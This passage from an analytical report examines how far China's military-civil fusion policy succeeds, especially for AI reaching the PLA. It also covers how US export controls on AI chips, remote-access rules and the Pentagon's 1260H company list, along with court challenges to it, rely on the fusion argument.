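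American patent applicants have a legal duty to disclose the earlier inventions they know of, which tends to lengthen their lists of citations and may explain part of the gap. Both countries also keep some military inventions secret, so a study of published patents cannot include them.

Ding's estimate for finance shows how much the comparison depends on assumptions. He starts with $17.5 billion a year on the Chinese side and then takes a quarter of it three times in succession:

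$17.5 billion × 25% × 25% × 25% ≈ $270 million

Ding compares his $270 million estimate with $4 billion a year from a single American programme, about fifteen times as much. His three identical round fractions look like rough judgements, and any errors in them multiply. If each were 50%, the Chinese total would be about $2.2 billion. That is eight times Ding's estimate but only a little over half the American figure, and all three would have to exceed 60% to close the gap. The $270 million figure is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that the American programme provides more money is fairly robust.

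There are several reasons to discount Chinese funding totals heavily. Kania and Laskai found more than 35 investment funds dedicated to fusion, expected to total over $68.5 billion. But officials often announce the amount they hope to raise, and some funds do not spend all they raise. Some may also send money back to the state-owned defence industry, which would not bring in new companies.

A more serious problem is that some of Ding's data, including his figure that 25% of purchasing goes through competitive bidding, predate 2015, when the PLA began to open more of its procurement to public bidding. In the AI award notices that McFaul and colleagues studied, private and state bidders had nearly equal success rates (61% and 63%), which suggests a more open market, although these rates exclude bidders below the top three.

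These success rates do not directly contradict the 25% figure either, because Ding's number measures how much of its purchasing the military opens to competition, while the AI notices show who wins the contracts it does open. Private firms could win public tenders as often as state firms while the PLA still awarded its largest contracts without a tender. New data would probably narrow Ding's gap, especially for AI, where the PLA has deliberately sought out commercial vendors, but it would take a very large change to reverse it.

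Ding's comparison also does not show whether fusion policy has made China better at this than it was before. A 2024 study in the journal *Defence and Peace Economics* found that fusion zones, areas set up to bring military and civilian organisations together, raised defence innovation in their regions. Both results can be true, because a policy can improve on a poor starting point and still leave China well behind the United States. The regional gain may also be larger than the national one, since firms and researchers can move into a zone from elsewhere in the country.

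### Patronage and procurement

Liao and Arostegui of the US Army War College explain why a decade of reform has not achieved more. In 2016 China broke up the General Armaments Department, an opaque and corrupt body that had controlled weapons research and purchasing, and divided its work among new organisations. The military then published lists of the equipment it needed, set pricing rules for civilian contractors and opened online bidding platforms. By 2022 the government had also created more than 30 industrial bases that offered tax breaks, subsidies and infrastructure to civilian firms entering the defence supply chain.

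Ten state-owned conglomerates still dominate the defense industry. Their executives hold the rank of vice-minister, which gives them influence over the officials who are supposed to buy from them at arm's length. According to Liao and Arostegui, this often leads to contracts with vague specifications, weak performance targets and flexible deadlines. A private firm with a better product has trouble competing when the buyer has not clearly specified what it needs.

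They also cite a finding that Chinese state-owned companies among the world's 500 largest earned 1.2% on their assets, against 3.2% for Chinese private ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers state companies in general and because a defence group that loses money on a weapon the state badly wants may still be doing its job. The slow progress on engines for the J-20 stealth fighter is a better example, because the military did not get what it wanted on time.

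Some apparently private suppliers are not independent of the state groups. In 2024 a tendering company that presented itself as a civilian contractor was implicated in a major leak of classified information while handling purchases for a PLA unit. The company was a subsidiary of CETC. Cases like this make it hard to tell from company names how far the PLA has moved beyond its old suppliers.

Corruption has reached the top of the system. Li Shangfu, a former head of the military's Equipment Development Department, lost his post in the purges of 2023 and 2024, as did the commander of the Rocket Force and several executives of state-owned defence enterprises. In October 2025 Beijing purged nine more senior military leaders, including a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Liao and Arostegui argue that such campaigns strengthen Xi's political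 control but make officers and managers afraid to take risks. That is plausible, since a frightened official would avoid buying from an unfamiliar start-up. But removing corrupt officials could also open the market to better suppliers, and it is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

The PLA sends representatives to oversee work at its contractors, but it has been short of qualified people, and by 2022 about 80% of the representatives were civilians on contract. Many came straight from the private sector and knew little about military procedures. Liao and Arostegui consider the problem especially serious at private companies, which have less influence than the state groups and less experience with military rules.

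### How the PLA can gain while fusion lags

Even so, Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, expects the pace and scale of China's military build-up to increase. Liao and Arostegui, though critical of fusion, credit it with real progress in research, including work on hypersonic glide vehicles, swarms of unmanned systems, and AI for command and surveillance.

Such gains are compatible with Ding's result, partly because his score compares China with the United States, a very demanding standard. Chinese experts regard the United States as the country with the highest level of fusion. China could score a third as well and still use civilian technology far better than it did ten years ago. The score also measures how well technology moves between the civilian and military sectors, and reflects little of how much technology there is to move. A military that makes poor use of an excellent civilian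 AI industry may gain more than one that makes efficient use of a mediocre one.

The PLA can also grow stronger without much help from fusion. Given enough money and time, state-owned defence enterprises and the universities that have long worked with them can produce advanced weapons by themselves, so a new missile or warship is poor evidence that fusion works. Liao and Arostegui do not separate what civilian organisations contributed to the weapons they list from what the traditional defence sector would have achieved alone. The civilian contribution to hypersonic vehicles, in particular, could be small.

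Progress is also uneven across technologies. Kania and Laskai thought in 2021 that fusion had begun to succeed in drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites, where commercial companies were already strong. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) put more weight on the danger, telling a congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy and might matter most in new domains such as space and cyberspace, and in technologies including AI and robotics. Fusion can look weak on average across the economy and still succeed in a few fields that matter a great deal in a war.

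AI may be one of them, because much of it can reach the PLA outside the channels that Ding measured. The PLA can use an open-weight model even if its developer has no defence licence, no money from a fusion fund and no trust in the military. A contractor using the model still has to get through the PLA's procurement system, with its patronage and poor supervision, but the most expensive part, training the model, has already taken place in the commercial economy. China's low integration score is therefore less reassuring about AI software than about jet engines.

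## How US export controls and company lists use the argument

American officials have written military-civil fusion into visa rules, export controls and company blacklists. The evidence required varies greatly among these measures, and an early visa rule required very little. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to most Chinese graduate students and researchers who had studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that "implements or supports" the fusion strategy. His proclamation defined the strategy as China acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to the military, which covers smuggling but leaves out most of what the policy does inside China. The proclamation named no organisations, so a student could not look up whether a particular university counted.

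The main instruments now in use define their targets more exactly.

| Instrument | What officials must show | What follows | Role of fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end-user rule | The exporter knew that the buyer was a military user or supported military uses | The exporter needs a licence for specified goods | Small |
| Entity List | Specific facts suggesting that an organisation threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Exporters need a licence, which officials often refuse | Optional |
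| AI chip controls | The chip exceeds a performance limit and the buyer is in China or has its headquarters there | Exporters need a licence | A main reason for covering the whole country |
| Section 1260H list | The company has certain ties to the Chinese state or is a "fusion contributor", and operates in the United States | The Pentagon and some other agencies cannot contract with it | One of several legal grounds |

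### Rules aimed at particular buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. Under its military end-user rule, exporters need a licence to sell specified goods to a buyer they know is a military end user, even though many of these goods could otherwise go to China without one. Until 2020 the rule for China covered only military uses. The bureau then extended it to military users, so even an ordinary purchase by the PLA can need a licence. The definition includes the armed forces, the police and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses such as developing or maintaining weapons. It can therefore cover a private company with PLA weapons contracts, but not a competitor that sells only to civilians.

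Fusion mainly makes this rule harder to enforce, since a Chinese company may hide its military customers or not know who they are. It does not help officials prove a case, because a national policy is not evidence about a particular buyer. The Pentagon's blacklist can partly help, because an exporter would have trouble pleading ignorance about a customer that the Pentagon has publicly called a military company. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that dealing with a listed company may create risks under the military end-user rule.

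The Entity List applies to named organisations. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation if specific facts give the committee reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is, or may become, involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Those activities do not have to involve the PLA. Commerce listed iFlytek and 27 other organisations in October 2019 over the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. That listing is not evidence that iFlytek serves the military, but its former subsidiary won PLA contracts, which are much better evidence of a military connection.

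When Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025, by contrast, it did cite the military, saying that the company and its subsidiaries advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Commerce named no PLA customer, contract or weapon in its public explanation, so it came close to treating advanced AI research as a military contribution in itself. Officials may have had more specific evidence that they did not publish. The House committees' account of visits to Zhipu by people associated with a PLA cyber unit appeared only in 2026, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the listing at the time.

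### Chip controls that cover the whole country

The controls on AI chips apply whether or not there is evidence that the buyer has military ties. They began in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to anyone in China and made refusal the default for most applications. The bureau justified this by describing how the PLA could use the chips to plan faster, conduct autonomous electronic warfare, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens, and mentioned the fusion strategy as part of China's effort to modernise its military.

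Another part of the rule covers Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Earlier controls applied only when those Americans knew they were contributing to a forbidden use. The bureau wrote that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell" which items serve such uses, so it required a licence even when nobody could determine the use. The same argument, that fusion hides the military user, supports restricting chip sales to all of China.

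This argument is more modest than the claim that Chinese law forces every company to help the PLA. It requires only that an American exporter cannot reliably tell where a chip or its output will end up. That is easy to believe given the ways civilian AI reaches the military. A chip seller can check who owns a customer, but not which contractors will later download the customer's model. But the argument does not show that the military benefit is large. Most of the chips would have gone to civilian work, so the case for restricting all of them depends on how much the PLA gains from the small share it uses and from the models that commercial laboratories train.

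The bureau tightened the controls in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the original limits. It also extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. When it explained another set of chip rules in the Federal Register in December 2024, the bureau noted that Chinese state media had called integrated circuits the "main battlefield" of the fusion strategy. That is evidence that Beijing considers chips important, but it does not help estimate how many reach the PLA.

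#### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which halted sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Nothing important about fusion had changed in those months, so the reversal must have had other reasons, such as trade negotiations and the wish to keep Chinese customers using American technology.

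In December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Officials now consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

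The exporter must also certify that the sale does not break the rules on military users and that the buyer will screen out forbidden remote users. These conditions work only if a company can separate civilian customers from military ones, which proponents of the fusion argument say is impossible. When the bureau explained the change, it did not mention fusion or say how the problem it had identified in 2022 had become manageable. Officials could still argue that imperfect screening is good enough for chips less advanced than the best American ones, but they would then be judging how much risk is acceptable, and no longer claiming that screening cannot work.

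#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies.

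According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

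The bureau gave military reasons for the rule, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the rule covers customers according to where they are headquartered, whatever their military ties. A Chinese games company would face the same limit as a weapons institute. The bureau did exempt commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it thought they did not pose the same threat. Officials therefore believe they can sometimes separate harmless uses from dangerous ones by task, even if not by company. Someone still has to check that a customer who rents chips to recommend videos does not use them to train a general model.

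#### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued on CNN in July 2025 that Washington need not worry about the PLA using American chips. He said the PLA could not rely on them because the United States could cut off the supply at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing power. Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake, but the argument has some force. A military that expects to use a system for decades would rather not depend on an adversary for replacements. Contractors such as 100 Trust already build their systems mainly with Huawei hardware.

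But the PLA does not avoid American chips altogether. One of its laboratories requested sixteen Nvidia H100s. Chips keep working after the supply stops, and a model trained on them remains useful after they are gone. The risk of a cut-off therefore matters much less for research and training than for equipment that the PLA must maintain in the field. Huang's argument also addresses only chips that the PLA itself would use. A commercial laboratory can train a better model on American chips and release it openly, and the PLA's contractors can then run it on Chinese chips.

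Huang's point about China's own computing power is harder to answer. Sixteen chips are few enough to smuggle or replace, so countrywide controls probably cannot keep the PLA from getting enough computing power for small projects. The controls are much more likely to matter for the largest training runs, which commercial companies carry out with many thousands of chips. The military case for the controls therefore depends mostly on what the PLA gains from those companies' models.

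### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify if it is owned by or affiliated with certain Chinese state bodies, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". The law originally defined contributors to include any company "knowingly receiving assistance" from the Chinese government through science and technology programmes that the government's military industrial planners had started.

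Congress widened the definition of a military-civil fusion contributor in 2024. A company can now qualify if it is affiliated with the PLA, the industry ministry (MIIT) or SASAC, the commission that manages the central government's shares in state enterprises. It can also qualify if the Chinese government has named it a "Single Champion", an award for leading manufacturers of specialised products. Other grounds include a military production licence and a connection with a fusion enterprise zone. A company can meet most of these grounds even if the PLA has never used anything it makes.

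#### The June 2026 update

The Pentagon announced its latest 1260H list on 8 June 2026 and published it two days later. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 65 additions and ten removals, which left 188 entities. Unitree's listing dates from June. Some accounts date it to February because the Pentagon published a similar list on 13 February, but DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) explains that the Pentagon withdrew that notice.

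The Pentagon had to give a reason for each listing, which makes it possible to see how much depends on fusion. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives these reasons for some of the best-known companies:

| Company | Why the Pentagon calls it a fusion contributor | Other tie |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Affiliated with MIIT | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC |
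| Baidu | Affiliated with MIIT | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC |
| BYD (electric cars) | Affiliated with MIIT; connected with a fusion zone | Affiliated with SASAC and MIIT |
| Unitree | "Little Giant" status | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC |
| JA Solar (solar panels) | "Little Giant" and "Single Champion" status | None given |
| Tencent | No fusion finding | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA |
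| SMIC (chips) | No fusion finding | Indirectly owned by SASAC |

The notice contains about 80 separate explanations, some covering a parent company and its subsidiaries. Fewer than half include a fusion finding, and only four rest on fusion alone: those for JA Solar, the sensor maker RoboSense and two drone companies called Autel. Removing fusion from the law would therefore leave most of the companies on the list, though often on equally vague grounds. The Pentagon does not explain what Alibaba's "indirect" affiliation with SASAC is. It cites Unitree's "Little Giant" status but not the rifles on the company's robots, which would have been more informative about military use.

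Since 30 June the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) expects the direct ban to have limited immediate effect, given the kind of companies listed. The Department of Homeland Security also cannot contract with listed companies, and the Energy Department cannot give them certain grants and loans. The list does not stop private Americans from buying their products.

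Being labelled may harm a company more than the ban does. In *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that supports the listings, called the update a "warning shot" at Beijing and Wall Street. Alibaba told a federal court in California that it was losing American backers and that the listing had no basis in fact or law, according to Tang's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). The drug services company WuXi AppTec had already sued in Washington on 11 June.

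*Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any fusion strategy. Baidu and BYD also rejected their listings. Beijing protested, and on 22 June it announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies. Alibaba's denial is consistent with what is known about Qwen, which the PLA can use without the company's help, but the Pentagon's published reason for listing Alibaba does not depend on Qwen.

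### How much evidence courts demand

The phone maker Xiaomi won the first major case in 2021. It had been listed under an older law, and Americans were then banned from investing in companies on that list. The Pentagon had cited a state award given to Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, and the company's investments in AI and 5G. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing in March. He held that affiliation meant something close to control or common ownership, and noted that hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the same award and that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics. In May, the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list.

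Section 1260H made the Pentagon's case easier by adding military-civil fusion as a ground for listing companies. But when Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, challenged its January 2024 listing, government lawyers reportedly concluded that they could not win, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. The Pentagon withdrew the listing that October and immediately relisted Hesai on new evidence. In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing and that of the drone maker DJI. He gave weight to the military applications of DJI's technology, even though the company's policies forbid military use.

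Both companies appealed, and in August 2026 both won in part. In DJI's case, the Pentagon had to support its findings that DJI knowingly received help through military planners' programmes and that it contributed to the defence industrial base. Garcia (2026), writing for the appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, accepted the first finding. China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article reported that such centres received subsidies and tax breaks. The court let the Pentagon infer that DJI had received them because the threshold for such evidence "is not high".

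However, the appeals court did not uphold the finding that DJI contributed to the defence industrial base, and sent the case back. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation, and Friedman had upheld the finding without looking at the classified version. The appeals court agreed with DJI that he was wrong to find enough support in the unclassified record. DJI was still on the June 2026 list, for partly new reasons, and the judges said it was unclear whether those reasons were factually supported or sufficient.

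Hesai won on procedural grounds four days later. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it, unless there is a specific reason for delay. DJI had lost a similar claim because it argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was plainly untrue of the world's leading drone maker. Hesai argued that the listing made it ineligible for government contracts, and the court agreed that this was enough.

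*Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties* (Foretek, 2026) reported that judges questioned the Pentagon's broad reading of "contributor" at the hearing in March, but their decision did not settle how broad the term is. This matters for companies like Alibaba, because the published finding that links it to fusion consists of its affiliation with a ministry. If courts require separate evidence that a company contributes to the defence industrial base, the Pentagon will need more than it has published about Alibaba. If the affiliation alone is enough, Alibaba will have to challenge the affiliation or the procedure.

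### Too many companies and too few

Critics can object that these tests cover far too much of the Chinese economy. MIIT oversees most of Chinese industry, so large manufacturers and internet companies normally deal with it. China has also named more than 14,000 "Little Giants". DJI told the appeals court that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same technology-centre status that the Pentagon had cited against DJI. The court rejected the comparison, partly because the Pentagon had never decided whether to list those companies, but the example shows that the status is weak evidence of military work.

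Supporters of the list can reply that military ties are often hidden, so a test that required a published PLA contract would miss many real suppliers. Listing is also fairly mild, since it does not seize property or ban ordinary trade, and a company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider. This is a reasonable defence of a rule about whom the Pentagon buys from, but it does not justify reading the list as a record of who arms the PLA. The defence also becomes weaker as other agencies and Congress attach further consequences to the list. DLA Piper says the list already informs investment screening and supply chain reviews.

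The June 2026 list leaves out most of the PLA's suppliers. Most private companies in CSET's data on PLA contracts are under no US sanctions. Sichuan Tengden, which sold combat drones to the Rocket Force, is not on the list, and neither are iFlytek, Zhipu or DeepSeek. In December 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) urged the Pentagon to add companies that supported fusion, including makers of large AI models.

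Some of these gaps follow from the law. The Pentagon can list only companies that operate in the United States, and a small contractor that sells software to one PLA unit may do no business there. The military end-user rule still applies to unlisted companies if the exporter knows about their military work. Officials could add more names to the Entity List, but small firms are easy to replace, and the PLA's AI suppliers include more than a thousand organisations that won only one contract in two years. The chip controls do not require officials to identify each supplier, but they cannot stop a contractor from downloading a Chinese model and running it on Huawei's chips.
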